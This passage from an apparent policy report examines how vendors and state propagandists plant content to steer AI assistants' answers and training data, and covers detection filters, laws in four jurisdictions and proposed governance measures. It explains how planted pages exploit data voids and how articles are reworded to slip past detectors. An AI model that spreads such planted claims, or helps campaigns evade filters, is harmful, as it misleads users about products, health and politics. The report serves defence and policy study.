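Zheng and colleagues also suggest that a filter can strengthen an attack by removing honest passages that contradict the false claim. With Granite Guardian as the filter, one model's answers got worse on 74 questions and better on 57. But at the rates in the table, Granite Guardian removed only about 17 of 2,780 passages, which is too few to explain 131 changed answers, so most of the changes were probably due to chance.

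C-GEO Guard cut the attack score by almost half, with no measurable loss of accuracy on average. Answer quality under attack barely changed, at 4.48 out of 5 compared with 4.49. Part of this success comes from training the guard on false pages written by the same model, and to the same instructions, as the test pages. When GPT-5.5 wrote the test pages instead, the guard cut the score from 55.7% to 22.1%, but accuracy with the honest rewrites fell from 86.8% to 82.6%. When the instructions were also new, the score fell less, from 50.6% to 34.4%.

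The benchmark used one false page among five, so it doesn't cover a campaign that supplies several of the pages. It also didn't test commercial assistants or attackers who rewrite pages to evade the guard. Even so, it shows that a small, inexpensive filter can help where general safety filters do not.

A simpler measure is to warn users about a whole subject. Ray found that when she asked about the best search consultants, AI Overviews included a warning that the field was full of "self-proclaimed experts", and Claude's answers often included a similar one. This avoids having to judge individual pages, but users must still work out which recommendations to trust.

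### Correction after release

Developers can correct an answer after someone reports it, but the fix may not cover similar claims, as Thomas Germain's hoaxes showed. Developers also have to accept the report, and Google and OpenAI did not accept reports about the fake support numbers.

Repairing a model's weights takes much more work than correcting a search index. Developers can reduce that work by keeping dated copies of the model and records of which pages went into each update.

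### Judging accounts instead of articles

A detector that reads only the article can't tell whether "one capsule a day lowers blood pressure" describes a tested medicine or Orvelin. It has to judge by style, and planted articles increasingly read like ordinary ones. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that fluent GEO text often lacks the harmful intent or unnatural language that existing defences look for. *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* (Montti, 2026) describes Google research suggesting that filters based on content quality may no longer be enough. *GEO-Bench* (2026) compares 15 manipulation methods and concludes that effective manipulation is "detectable but hard to filter". A vendor can also run an article through a detector and reword it until it passes. The bicycle campaign in China switched from rankings to "corrections" within days, though not necessarily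 to avoid detection.

Coordination is harder to hide, because clients pay for many articles on many accounts. To hide the signs that led Tang and colleagues to the Chinese network, a vendor would have to give each client separate accounts, vary the titles and spread the posts over months, which would make the service slower and more expensive.

The evidence for this approach is still limited, since Tang and colleagues could check their rule on only a few ordinary accounts. Honest publishers also produce some of the same signs, for instance when dozens of newspapers carry one news agency's story on the same morning. A platform would therefore need to see several signs before removing an account, and to give the owner a way to appeal.

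AI developers don't have the best signals. A platform can see which accounts share a phone number, a device or a payment method, whereas a developer sees only a web page with a name on it. But Tang and colleagues worked from public titles, dates and account names, which any search company can collect. Having both kinds of data doesn't guarantee that a company will use them. Baidu, for example, owns both the platform Baijiahao and Wenxin, the assistant that cited the network most.

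Platforms could share a list of suspended accounts without revealing users' private data. But most of the other assistants reached the network's articles through copies on other sites, so they would also have to check pages against the titles or text of the removed articles.

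## What do current laws and regulators cover?

China, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all forbid much of what a dishonest GEO vendor sells, mainly through advertising and consumer laws that predate AI assistants and apply to the people who publish a claim. Newer platform and AI laws apply to the companies that carry the claim or train on it, but few of their requirements concern whether the claim is true.

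### China: advertising rules and small fines

Article 14 of China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be recognizable as advertising. The national market regulator's *互联网广告可识别性执法指南* (2024), a guide to enforcing this rule online, treats a platform user who posts an advertisement as its publisher. A GEO vendor is therefore responsible for what it posts through its own accounts. Text without an advertising label can still count as an advertisement, because officials look at whether it promotes goods or services.

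The guide specifically covers reviews, shared experiences and explanatory articles that have a shopping link but no label, as well as advertisements disguised as news. Articles written for AI assistants don't need a shopping link to be effective, so officials may have to rely on the guide's general clause about other unrecognizable advertising. A company can promote its own goods on its own website without a label. A platform counts as the publisher if it posts an advertisement itself, or if it interferes with the ranking and adds shopping links in a way that amounts to advertising. The guide doesn't cover an assistant that repeats an advertisement it has found.

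Penalties for unlabelled advertising can be very small. 河南省政府's *鹤壁市市场监管局办理的某网红探店违法发布广告案* (2025) describes an influencer who was paid to make a video about a home-textiles shop and did not label it as an advertisement. The maximum fine was 100,000 yuan, but officials imposed 2,000, partly because it was a first offence and few people had shared the video. Low sharing is a better reason for leniency towards influencers than towards GEO vendors, whose accounts can affect an assistant's answers with hardly any followers.

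A newer guide deals with rankings. Chinese law restricts words such as "best" in advertising, with some exemptions for claims that a company can support. *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* (李, 倪 and colleagues, 2026) explains that since June 2026 a "number one" claim has not qualified for one of these exemptions if it covers an area smaller than a province or a category narrower than the official industry classifications. Sellers can no longer use that exemption by inventing a tiny category and ranking first in it, a tactic found in many listicles.

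Regulators have fined at least two GEO vendors 50,000 yuan (about $7,300) each. The first, Baifu in Beijing, had published articles on many sites claiming a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate, to raise its position in AI search. According to 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026), it had adapted the figures from competitors' publicity. Inspectors also found six worthless award plaques, bought for 2,400 yuan, on its office wall.

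Baifu placed AI-written articles for clients under contracts that promised a position in the top three or top five. It did not check whether the articles were true and could not say where their data came from. However, the case mainly concerned Baifu's false claims about itself, and 每日经济新闻 reports no penalty for any of Baifu's 27 clients. In October 2026, Shenzhen's regulator fined a small vendor for mass-producing false rankings, according to IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* (2026).

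These fines are unlikely to deter a successful vendor. Some vendors charge a listed company about 50,000 yuan a quarter, so three months of fees from one such client could cover the fine.

Scholars disagree about whether Chinese law needs to change. In Caixin Global's report, Professor Zhao Binghao argues that the definition of GEO abuse, the liability and the penalties are all unsettled. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, disagree with him about the typical case. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026), they point out that advertising and competition law already prohibit invented rankings and expert reviews. A regulator does not have to prove that an AI assistant cited the article containing them or that anyone believed it. The Baifu case supports their view.

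A regulator would find it harder to prove that a vendor disrupted the assistant itself. Chen and Zhu argue that one false answer is not enough, and that investigators would need repeated tests over time and records of what the vendor published. They also describe a case that current rules handle badly, in which a vendor publishes many articles that are each roughly accurate but misleading together.

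A brand can't easily avoid responsibility by leaving everything to its vendor. The lawyer Liao Huaixue told the World Internet Conference that the brand starts the process and benefits most from it, so pleading ignorance carries "limited weight in regulatory proceedings".

### The 2026 campaign against data poisoning

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has gone further than the market regulator by addressing AI developers as well as vendors. It announced a four-month campaign on 30 April 2026, six weeks after the CCTV broadcast, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). The notice, translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists malicious marketing through GEO as a form of data poisoning, alongside tampering with training data and forging authoritative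 data. It also covers people who sell poisoning tools or tutorials.

The same item criticizes assistants that fail to cross-check their sources, warn users of risks or mark reference links. Other items in the notice cover developers who train on unlawful or poorly checked data, and open-source sites that do not deal with high-risk datasets and models.

By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, removed more than six million items of unlawful content and taken down nine open-source datasets, according to the campaign's first progress report, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The campaign also targeted unregistered models and missing AI labels, so these figures don't measure how much of the work concerned planted content. The report also mentions that Jiangsu province collected tips about data poisoning from the public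 and that DeepSeek had added checks for abnormal data when collecting and preparing training text.

The second report, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), appeared on 2 September. Its examples include distorted literary classics and fake disaster scenes, but it mentions neither GEO nor data poisoning. Tang and colleagues mistakenly attribute the April notice's wording on malicious GEO to this report. This error weakens the suggestion that the bicycle campaign changed its articles in early September because of the regulator's report.

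China's 2023 rules on generative AI services also apply after a model has learned something unlawful. A provider that discovers unlawful output must stop it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Providers must also take effective measures to improve the accuracy of their training data and answers. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, but not a company that runs a model only for its own staff.

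### The European Union: consumer law reaches further than the AI Act

In a briefing for the European Parliament, *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Bentzen (2025) names the AI Act and the Digital Services Act among the relevant laws. But older consumer law is more useful against a dishonest seller. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states apply through national law, bans undisclosed paid articles, fake consumer reviews and sellers who pose as consumers. It also covers people who act on a seller's behalf, including GEO vendors. A separate food law forbids claims that a food prevents, treats or cures disease, so labelling the Orvelin article as an advertisement would not make it legal.

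The Digital Services Act covers the companies that carry the article. A hosting company isn't liable for unlawful content it doesn't know about, but it can become liable if it learns of the content and doesn't act promptly. It must also give people a way to report such content. Platforms must let users declare that a post is commercial, which helps honest advertisers but doesn't stop a vendor from skipping the declaration.

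Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks that their services create for public health, elections and other public interests. Google Search and Bing have had these duties since 2023. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, but the duties begin only four months after the European Commission notifies a company that it has designated its service. A chatbot that answers from its weights alone fits the law's definition of a search engine less well, because it doesn't search websites. The duties concern the design of the whole service, so one false answer about a supplement would not necessarily breach them.

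The AI Act is the only one of these EU laws with duties at the training stage. Developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce this from August 2026, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In the official template, large developers list the top 10% of domains by amount of scraped text. A small blog about Orvelin would probably be missing from the list, and a post on a large platform would appear only under the platform's name. The developer does not have to check whether what the blog or the post says is true.

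Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. One risk the code covers is "harmful manipulation", meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people. A foreign campaign that biased an assistant's political answers might qualify, but a supplement seller's campaign almost certainly would not.

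The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, explicitly mention data poisoning. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of them by up to 16 months. The delay makes little difference to planted content, because an assistant that recommends supplements isn't normally a high-risk system.

From August 2026, the Act also requires publishers to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a vendor could avoid it by having an employee check each article and taking responsibility for what it publishes.

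EU sanctions cover some political content. Since 2022, the EU has banned the distribution of content from RT, Sputnik and other listed Russian outlets, and the Commission considers that search engines must remove these outlets' pages. The sanctions on TigerWeb, the company behind the Pravda network, freeze its assets and forbid people in the EU from giving it money or other resources. They do not forbid an AI assistant from citing a Pravda page. If that page copies an RT article, the distribution ban may apply, but the EU wrote the ban with television channels and websites in mind, not a model that rewrites the article in its own words.

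### The United States: strong rules for sellers, few for developers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive advertising wherever it appears. Its rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, prohibits a business from passing off a website it controls as a source of independent reviews of its products. This closely matches the Orvelin seller's network of "independent" sites. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. If the seller pays a blogger it does not control, the payment should be disclosed under the FTC's endorsement guidance. Under the same guidance, advertising agencies and other intermediaries may also be liable for their part.

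The companies that carry the article have much more protection, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms and search engines from most legal claims over content that other people provide. It is unsettled whether Section 230 also protects a company when its own model writes the answer. A developer can argue that the false statement came from a web page, while an injured user can argue that the assistant chose the statement, reworded it and left out the signs that it came from an advertisement.

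The Foreign Agents Registration Act, under which Clock Tower X filed its contracts with Israel, also requires agents of foreign governments to label their material. The Act does not require AI developers to pass those labels on to users, and it has little effect on people who work entirely abroad, such as the Pravda network's operators in Crimea. In February 2025, the Justice Department limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which makes prosecution over an unlabelled website unlikely.

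No federal law requires developers to keep planted content out of their training data. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training datasets, but not to verify what the datasets contain. The main federal advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), voluntary guidance that the National Security Agency issued with other US agencies and partners in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It covers the attacks through expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots that Carlini and colleagues studied, and recommends recording where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes.

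### The United Kingdom: consumer law and an online-safety exception

British consumer law resembles the European directive that much of it came from, but the British regulator has stronger powers. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans undisclosed paid articles, fake consumer reviews, and services that help businesses produce such reviews. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. A big supplement company could therefore face a fine far larger than the fines on Chinese GEO vendors.

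The Online Safety Act 2023 covers platforms where users post content and services that search more than one website. Ofcom, the regulator, told companies in November 2024 that this can include AI chatbots that search the web. These services must reduce the risk of users encountering illegal content such as fraud. But the Act's definition of illegal content excludes offences under the main consumer-protection law. A service therefore doesn't have to act on an undisclosed advertisement just because it breaks that law, only if it has reason to think the advertisement amounts to fraud or another offence the Act covers.

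The Act covers foreign interference, an offence that can include knowingly spreading false information for a foreign state. Since July 2025, people who carry out political influence work in the UK under the direction of a foreign government must also register, unless an exemption applies. As in the US, this duty applies to the person doing the work, not to an AI assistant that later repeats the material. British advice on protecting AI data, including the government's January 2025 code of practice on AI cybersecurity, is voluntary.

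### One supplement listicle in four jurisdictions

The Orvelin seller hires a vendor to publish "The ten best supplements for blood pressure" under the name of an invented health magazine. The article ranks Orvelin first and claims it works as well as prescription medicine. An assistant retrieves the article and recommends Orvelin without mentioning the seller. The table shows who would probably be held responsible for this.

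| Who, and at which step | China | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, when publishing | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Vendor, when publishing | Liable | Liable if acting for the seller | May be liable | Liable if acting for the seller |
| Platform, when hosting | Must act once aware | Must act once aware or risk liability | Usually protected | Must act if it amounts to fraud |
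| Search engine, when retrieving | Must drop clearly unlawful results | Broad risk duties if very large | Usually protected | Must reduce the risk of fraud |
| Developer, when training | Must work to improve data accuracy | Must summarize the data | No federal duty | Voluntary guidance |
| Developer, when answering | Must correct unlawful output once aware | No clear duty for one false answer | Unsettled | Must reduce the risk of fraud if it searches the web |

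The first row is the strongest in every jurisdiction, but only if a regulator can find the seller. An invented magazine can hide who paid for the article, and the seller may be in another country. An assistant could recommend Orvelin in Britain because of an article a Chinese vendor wrote for Chinese readers.

If a user believes the answer, stops taking prescribed medicine and has a stroke, they could sue the seller for the false claim. Suing the developer would be much harder, because courts have long been reluctant to treat bad information as a defective product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper who had injured her foot by following its advice to leave grated horseradish on for two to five hours. The advice should have said minutes. A US appeals court ruled similarly in 1991 against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying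 on an encyclopedia of mushrooms.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but not information. An injured user would have to argue that the fault was in how the AI assistant selects and checks sources, not just in the sentence it produced. The developer could reply that it had warned users to check medical answers.

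Defamation cases give some idea of how courts treat AI answers, although neither case below involved planted content. In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. Four months later, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false statement about the funding of the campaign group Campact. People and organizations defamed by an assistant have a recognized type of claim, but a shopper who gets a bad recommendation may not.

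### False claims that belong to nobody

The law covers the claim less well once it spreads beyond the original article. If a wellness blogger repeats it without being paid, the post isn't an advertisement, so advertising law doesn't apply to the blogger. Because reposts and stored copies can outlast the seller's pages, Chen and Zhu argue that the seller, the platforms and the AI provider should each correct what they control.

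These laws apply even less to state media text. A government can legally publish its own account of events in its own country, and a foreign website can usually repost it without breaking advertising, fraud or disclosure law. Sanctions cover only listed outlets. State media text is therefore mostly lawful, even though it is perhaps the material with the best evidence of influence on commercial models.

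Claims already in a released model's weights are the hardest case, because an order against the seller cannot change them. In China, the provider of a public AI service must correct unlawful output it discovers. In the other three jurisdictions, no rule clearly requires a developer to remove a false product claim that its model learned from a lawfully crawled page.

US regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021, the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models that it had trained on users' photos after misleading them about how it would use the photos. But the FTC's case was based on how Everalbum had obtained and used the photos. The same argument would not work against a developer that collects a false article from the open web, because the developer has deceived nobody.

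European data-protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected, which may help someone when a model states a falsehood about them. That right doesn't apply to a false claim about a supplement such as Orvelin, because the claim isn't personal data.

Even a duty to correct a model would have limited effect once its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The AI Act allows the Commission to have a model withdrawn from the market in serious cases, and China's campaign holds open-source sites responsible for removing high-risk models. Neither measure deletes the copies people have already downloaded. A clinic that runs one of those copies on its own computers may never hear about the correction, and its only practical way to find out what the model learned about Orvelin is to ask it.

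## What is the case for governance, and which measures hold up?

The argument for outside rules on planted content has four premises:

1. Planting is cheap, and its cost falls on users who can't see it.
2. AI developers bear only part of the harm, so they do less about it than the public would want.
3. Many developers train on the same archives, so one planted page can reach many models.
4. The effects can continue after the page has gone, so taking it down is not enough.

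If all four premises are true, sellers and developers won't solve the problem by themselves, and somebody else has to require a solution or pay for one. The evidence is stronger for some premises than for others, which affects what kind of rules make sense.

### Is planting cheap because it rarely works?

The low price of planting content is well documented, with one vendor publishing 13 posts for $14. The best counterargument is that most planted content has no effect. Martinez reviewed 45 studies and found no technique that had a lasting effect across several assistants on whether they find a page. In one benchmark from that review, only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area significantly improved a page's ranking. In another, where a search first had to retrieve the pages, optimizing the main text reduced citations by about 6%.

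In those tests, rewritten pages competed with many others on the same subject, so the tests provide little evidence about data voids, where a few pages were enough to get an invented concept into most of the assistants tested. The premise therefore holds for narrow questions but is doubtful for broad ones.

A low success rate also doesn't deter a seller with very low costs. If Orvelin earns $20 a bottle, one sale covers a $14 campaign, even if thousands of people ignore the recommendation. A customer who stops taking prescribed medicine could lose far more than $20, and the seller bears none of that loss unless somebody traces the claim.

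Wen and colleagues argue that citations show users only the pages the assistant chose, not the ones it passed over. They are replying to people who argue that links to sources make AI answers as open to challenge as ordinary search results. Users also can't tell from a link who paid for the page.

### Don't developers already want users' trust?

AI companies have an incentive to keep their answers reliable, and some of them act on it. Google extended its spam rules to AI answers, and OpenAI's research agent cited almost no user-generated content when researchers tested it. Answers to ordinary factual questions have become more accurate without a law requiring it.

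However, users lose trust in a developer over an error only if they notice it and blame the assistant. Someone who calls a fake airline number will probably find out, but someone who buys a mediocre supplement or reads a slanted account of a war may never know. Commercial pressure is therefore weakest for the errors that advertisers and propagandists most want to cause. It isn't always enough for visible errors either, since Google and OpenAI both rejected reports about the fake support numbers.

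Better filters would help, but they could still let through accurate articles that a company had secretly paid for.

### How much do shared archives and lasting effects add?

DFRLab expects small developers and those who release open-weight models to be most exposed to propaganda in Common Crawl, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to check it rigorously. Everyone benefits from cleaning a shared archive, but no single company has much reason to pay for it. However, a page in the archive can reach many developers without affecting many models, because developers filter their own copies. DFRLab could not get Meta's model to reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 archived pages from one Russian campaign.

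There is good evidence that manipulated content has lasting effects on search indexes, at least over several days. The evidence for lasting effects on model weights comes mostly from small models or unusually concentrated falsehoods. That is too little to justify heavy restrictions on training, but enough to justify keeping records, because a developer that never listed the pages in its training data can't reconstruct the list when a problem appears two years later.

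### What the ICML position paper proposes

In a paper presented at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, Wen and colleagues raise two concerns. The first is concentrated influence. When many people rely on a few assistants, a small change in which pages an assistant reads can alter many answers at once. The second is hidden sponsorship, in which promotion enters an answer as evidence and loses any label that marked it as advertising. They add that academics have mostly studied fixed collections of pages, whereas vendors test their work on live assistants every day and so see effects that researchers miss.

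The paper's experiment only partly supports the first concern. The researchers gave seven models 30 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair had the same meaning but slightly different wording. The Gemini models cited different sets of websites for the two questions in every pair, while GPT-4o did so in 13% of pairs. The researchers don't report how much the citations change when the same question is repeated, so ordinary variation may explain much of the difference. Unstable citations make it harder for a single planted page to reach everyone, although vendors can respond by writing a version of the page for each likely question.

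The paper has four main proposals:

- **Ways to contest answers.** Assistants would have a "Why this answer" panel and a button for alternative evidence, and regulators would require a general description of how each system selects sources.
- **Disclosure.** Assistants would mark answers that rest on sources with a clear commercial connection.
- **Outside audits.** Independent auditors would put a fixed set of questions to several assistants every day for two weeks, then weekly, and save the answers and citations.
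- **Measures of persistence.** Researchers would track how long a company or page keeps appearing in answers, as well as whether it appears at all.

Few users open the links they already have, so the panel would probably help journalists and auditors more than shoppers. The audits and persistence measures are more promising because they would supply the missing long-run evidence.

Audits are also affordable. Wen and colleagues put the cost at roughly $50–$300, but their price list shows that this covers only search fees. Queries that also produce an answer cost between $73 and $975, depending on the service and on whether the auditor runs 10,000 or 30,000 of them. Even the highest figure is far below what some Chinese vendors charge a client per quarter. A study that Martinez reviews suggests starting with seven or eight repeats of each question. At eight repeats a day for two weeks, 10,000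 queries would cover only about 90 questions. Paying people to check the answers and trace the pages to their sponsors would be the larger expense.

### Eight measures compared

The table includes the paper's ideas and several others.

| Measure | How it would work | Who would act | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor disclosure | Sellers label paid pages, and assistants repeat the label | Advertising regulators, developers | Sellers leave out the label |
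| Vendor liability | Vendors answer for what they publish and keep records of clients, accounts and sources | Consumer and market regulators | Vendors move abroad or keep closing and reopening |
| Training-data transparency | Outsiders can check whether a page was in a model's training data | Legislators, developers | Developers publish vague summaries |
| Shared archive audits | A public list flags pages from known campaigns | Archives, researchers, funders | Campaigns use new domains and reposts |
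| Researcher access | Researchers can run many queries and see which sites an assistant may use | Regulators, developers | Developers provide a different system from the public one |
| Incident reporting | One body collects reports and passes them to all developers | Governments, international bodies | Developers dismiss reports as unrepeatable |
| Correction duties | Developers fix a proven error and test similar questions | Legislators, courts | Developers patch only the reported wording |
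| Support for reliable content | Funders pay for good pages on poorly covered questions | Developers, foundations, public bodies | Sponsors pose as reliable publishers |

### Rules for sellers and vendors

Disclosure alone does little against a seller who wants to hide. To avoid labelling honest pages by mistake, Wen and colleagues would trigger labels only on unambiguous signals, such as affiliate links or code that marks a link as sponsored. But a covert advertiser can leave those signals out and look neutral, while an honest one gets a warning label. Wen and colleagues warn that companies that hide their motives can do better than those that advertise openly, and their labels could increase that advantage.

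Disclosure is more useful where a page already names its sponsor, as the Israeli-funded websites do, but the assistant omits the name. An assistant that had to include it wouldn't need to detect anything. It could also say when a recommendation comes from the recommended company's own site. Critics object that labels make people distrust accurate information. Wen and colleagues suggest testing the wording in experiments and adding a note that a commercial connection doesn't make a claim wrong.

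Vendor liability is stronger because a vendor may work for hundreds of clients, so a single case could affect many campaigns. A vendor would need to record only who the client was, which accounts carried the articles, and where each factual claim came from. An honest small agency already has most of this information. Fines would have to rise with revenue to deter successful vendors.

China now also has voluntary GEO standards on visibility metrics, contracts, pricing and manipulation (Pentzek, 2026, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*). Voluntary rules mostly attract vendors who want to look respectable, but a regulator could use these standards to judge what a careful vendor would have done.

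Liability also largely avoids the objection about who decides what is true. A regulator can show that a vendor invented a customer review or hid a payment without ruling on any scientific or political dispute. Martinez recommends regulating such conduct instead of listing acceptable formats, because assistants change too quickly. Vendors can also change their formats quickly.

The measure has little to offer against the Pravda network, whose operators work under the protection of a government that benefits from it.

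### Records, archives and access

The training-data summaries that EU law requires are too coarse to show whether a model trained on a particular page. A lookup service would be more useful, because an investigator could enter an address and learn whether the page was in the final training set without seeing the rest of the data. DFRLab had to infer this by testing whether a model could reproduce the articles. If the service were fully public, vendors could also use it to learn which sites get through the filters, so developers might limit detailed searches to approved researchers.

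Such rules could be hardest on open developers. Those who publish their data are easier to criticize and sue than those who disclose nothing, and a small team can't run the same compliance system as Google. A fair rule would give developers credit for data they have already made public and place more duties on those whose models have more users.

DFRLab recommends auditing important archives so that developers can filter harmful material before training on it. Maintainers of several image collections added digital fingerprints after an earlier poisoning study, which is some evidence that maintainers respond to audits. Common Crawl says it can't edit its archive files, so a separate list of suspect addresses would be more practical than deletion. However, the list would miss copied text, and most of the Chinese state media text in training data is copied.

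A list of propaganda sites can also be abused. A government could press the compilers to add newspapers that criticize it, and a company could try to have a rival's site listed. The compilers should therefore publish their evidence for each entry and let the site's owner appeal. Developers could choose among several lists, but this protects a wrongly listed site only if they don't all adopt the same one.

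Researchers also need access to the assistants. Wen and colleagues suggest supervised test environments and summaries of the sites that each system may retrieve. They cite as models the regulatory sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires and the AI Airlock, a British programme for medical AI. Those programmes supervise the testing of AI products, so governments would have to adapt them for outsiders who want to audit a finished assistant. Auditors should also repeat some questions in the public app, because a developer's test version may behave differently.

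### Reporting errors and ordering corrections

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which lists the Chinese poisoning case from March 2026. A reporting system would add the most to this if it alerted every developer, because fixing one assistant doesn't fix the others.

Reports would need a standard of evidence that suits systems whose answers vary. Suppose a fake phone number appears in one answer in fifty. A reviewer who asks ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and would need to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance. At the prices Wen and colleagues list, 150 answers would cost between about $1 and $5, which a large developer can reasonably afford. The same standard would make it harder for a company to file false reports about a competitor.

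A duty to correct errors goes further. It could require the developer to fix the answer within a set time and then test related questions, because a fix can miss similar claims. If the error is in a model's weights, the developer should have to correct what users read rather than produce a new model. The developer of a downloadable model can at least publish a correction for people who run their own copies.

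Of the eight measures, this one carries the greatest risk of state abuse. A government that can order an assistant to correct "false" answers can also order it to deny a massacre or a corrupt contract. China's requirement to correct unlawful output applies to political speech as well as fake products. A safer law would cover only a short list of checkable facts, such as phone numbers, web addresses, whether a product exists, and medical claims that already need official approval. It would exclude political claims and let developers appeal to a court. Most propaganda would remain untouched, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for keeping governments out of political answers.

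### Reliable publishers block crawlers while propagandists invite them

None of these measures adds good information to an archive or an index, and many of the publishers who produce it bar AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of more than 3,000 news sites that a rating organization considered reliable with those of several hundred that it considered sources of misinformation. The share of reliable sites that barred at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share was 9%.

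Later counts cover other kinds of site. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites on 25 November 2026. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, a news-industry standards body, covers about 500 publishers. Search Engine Journal reports a count by the company BuzzStream of the largest British and American news sites. In October 2026, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues examined 569 business-software and finance start-ups for *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026).

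| Sites | Block Common Crawl | Block OpenAI's training crawler | Block OpenAI's search crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest UK and US news sites (BuzzStream) | 75% | 62% | – |
| Reliable news sites, May 2025 (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 48% | 52% | – |
| News publishers (IPTC) | 41% | 38% | 20% |
| 10,000 most popular sites (AnswerIndex) | 18% | 17% | 7% |
| Misinformation sites, May 2025 (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 3% | 5% | – |
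| Start-ups (Mehri and colleagues) | 2% | 2% | under 1% |

The AnswerIndex figures have been corrected. AnswerIndex first reported that 25% of popular sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, because it had counted sites that denied access to their robots.txt file as blocking everything. Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of AI visibility, but their finding is unsurprising, since start-ups use their websites to attract attention.

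Blocking could raise the share of misleading pages in training data. Suppose an archive holds 900 reliable pages and 100 misleading ones on a subject. If blocking removes 48% of the reliable pages and 3% of the misleading ones, 468 reliable and 97 misleading pages remain, and the misleading share rises from 10% to 17%. In practice, the change depends on how many pages each blocking site has and how many older copies the archive keeps.

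The gap between reliable and misleading sites is also less clear than the robots.txt files suggest. Those files are only requests, and some sites block crawlers without announcing it. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues visited the sites using the name of Anthropic's crawler, 25% of the reliable sites and 26% of the misinformation sites appeared to block them. The researchers did not examine training data. Allowing crawlers isn't a sign of unreliability either. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites* lists The Independent and Politico among the large sites that allowed all 11 crawlers in the BuzzStream study.

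Still, some propagandists want crawlers to visit. DFRLab thinks the page directory on the Pravda network's English site helped it get into Common Crawl.

Publishers have a good reason to block AI crawlers. An executive at The Telegraph told BuzzStream that there is "almost no value exchange" with AI companies. According to Axios' *The digital world disruption*, small publishers lost 60% of their visits from search engines over two years, compared with 22% for large ones. Many publishers use access as a bargaining tool. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the newspaper's owner, Dow Jones, has barred all crawlers by default since May and allows more than 60 by name. Three of those belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language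 publisher sites now bar all crawlers by default.

Rich developers can therefore buy access to content that open archives lose. Common Crawl's crawler is the most blocked in both the BuzzStream and IPTC counts, so models built on free data will probably suffer most. *terms.txt* (2026) adds that robots.txt gives publishers poor control. More than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots with several purposes, so a publisher who blocks AI training may also disappear from search. Rules aimed at commercial developers can also shut out archives and academic researchers.

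AI companies have promised publishers a single standard instruction for blocking crawlers, according to CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026). Small publishers would no longer have to track dozens of crawler names, but easier blocking may widen the gap unless publishers have a better reason to allow crawling.

### Paying for answers to neglected questions

Payment could give publishers a reason to fill data voids, the topics on which little reliable content exists. Publishers have mostly either signed licensing deals or sued, and the Reuters Institute describes groups of publishers that now negotiate together. Collective bargaining matters for data voids because individual deals have gone mainly to large publishers, while the missing pages may be on subjects left to smaller ones, such as a local election or an obscure supplement.

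Developers know best which questions their assistants answer from one or two weak pages. They could publish anonymous lists of these subjects, and a fund could pay universities, libraries or small newsrooms to cover them. Vendors would be tempted to use the lists too, so the funded pages should be ready before a list is published. Experiments support the general idea, because models often follow an accurate source in the prompt over a false claim from training. But nobody has tested whether paying for pages makes answers about neglected subjects more reliable.

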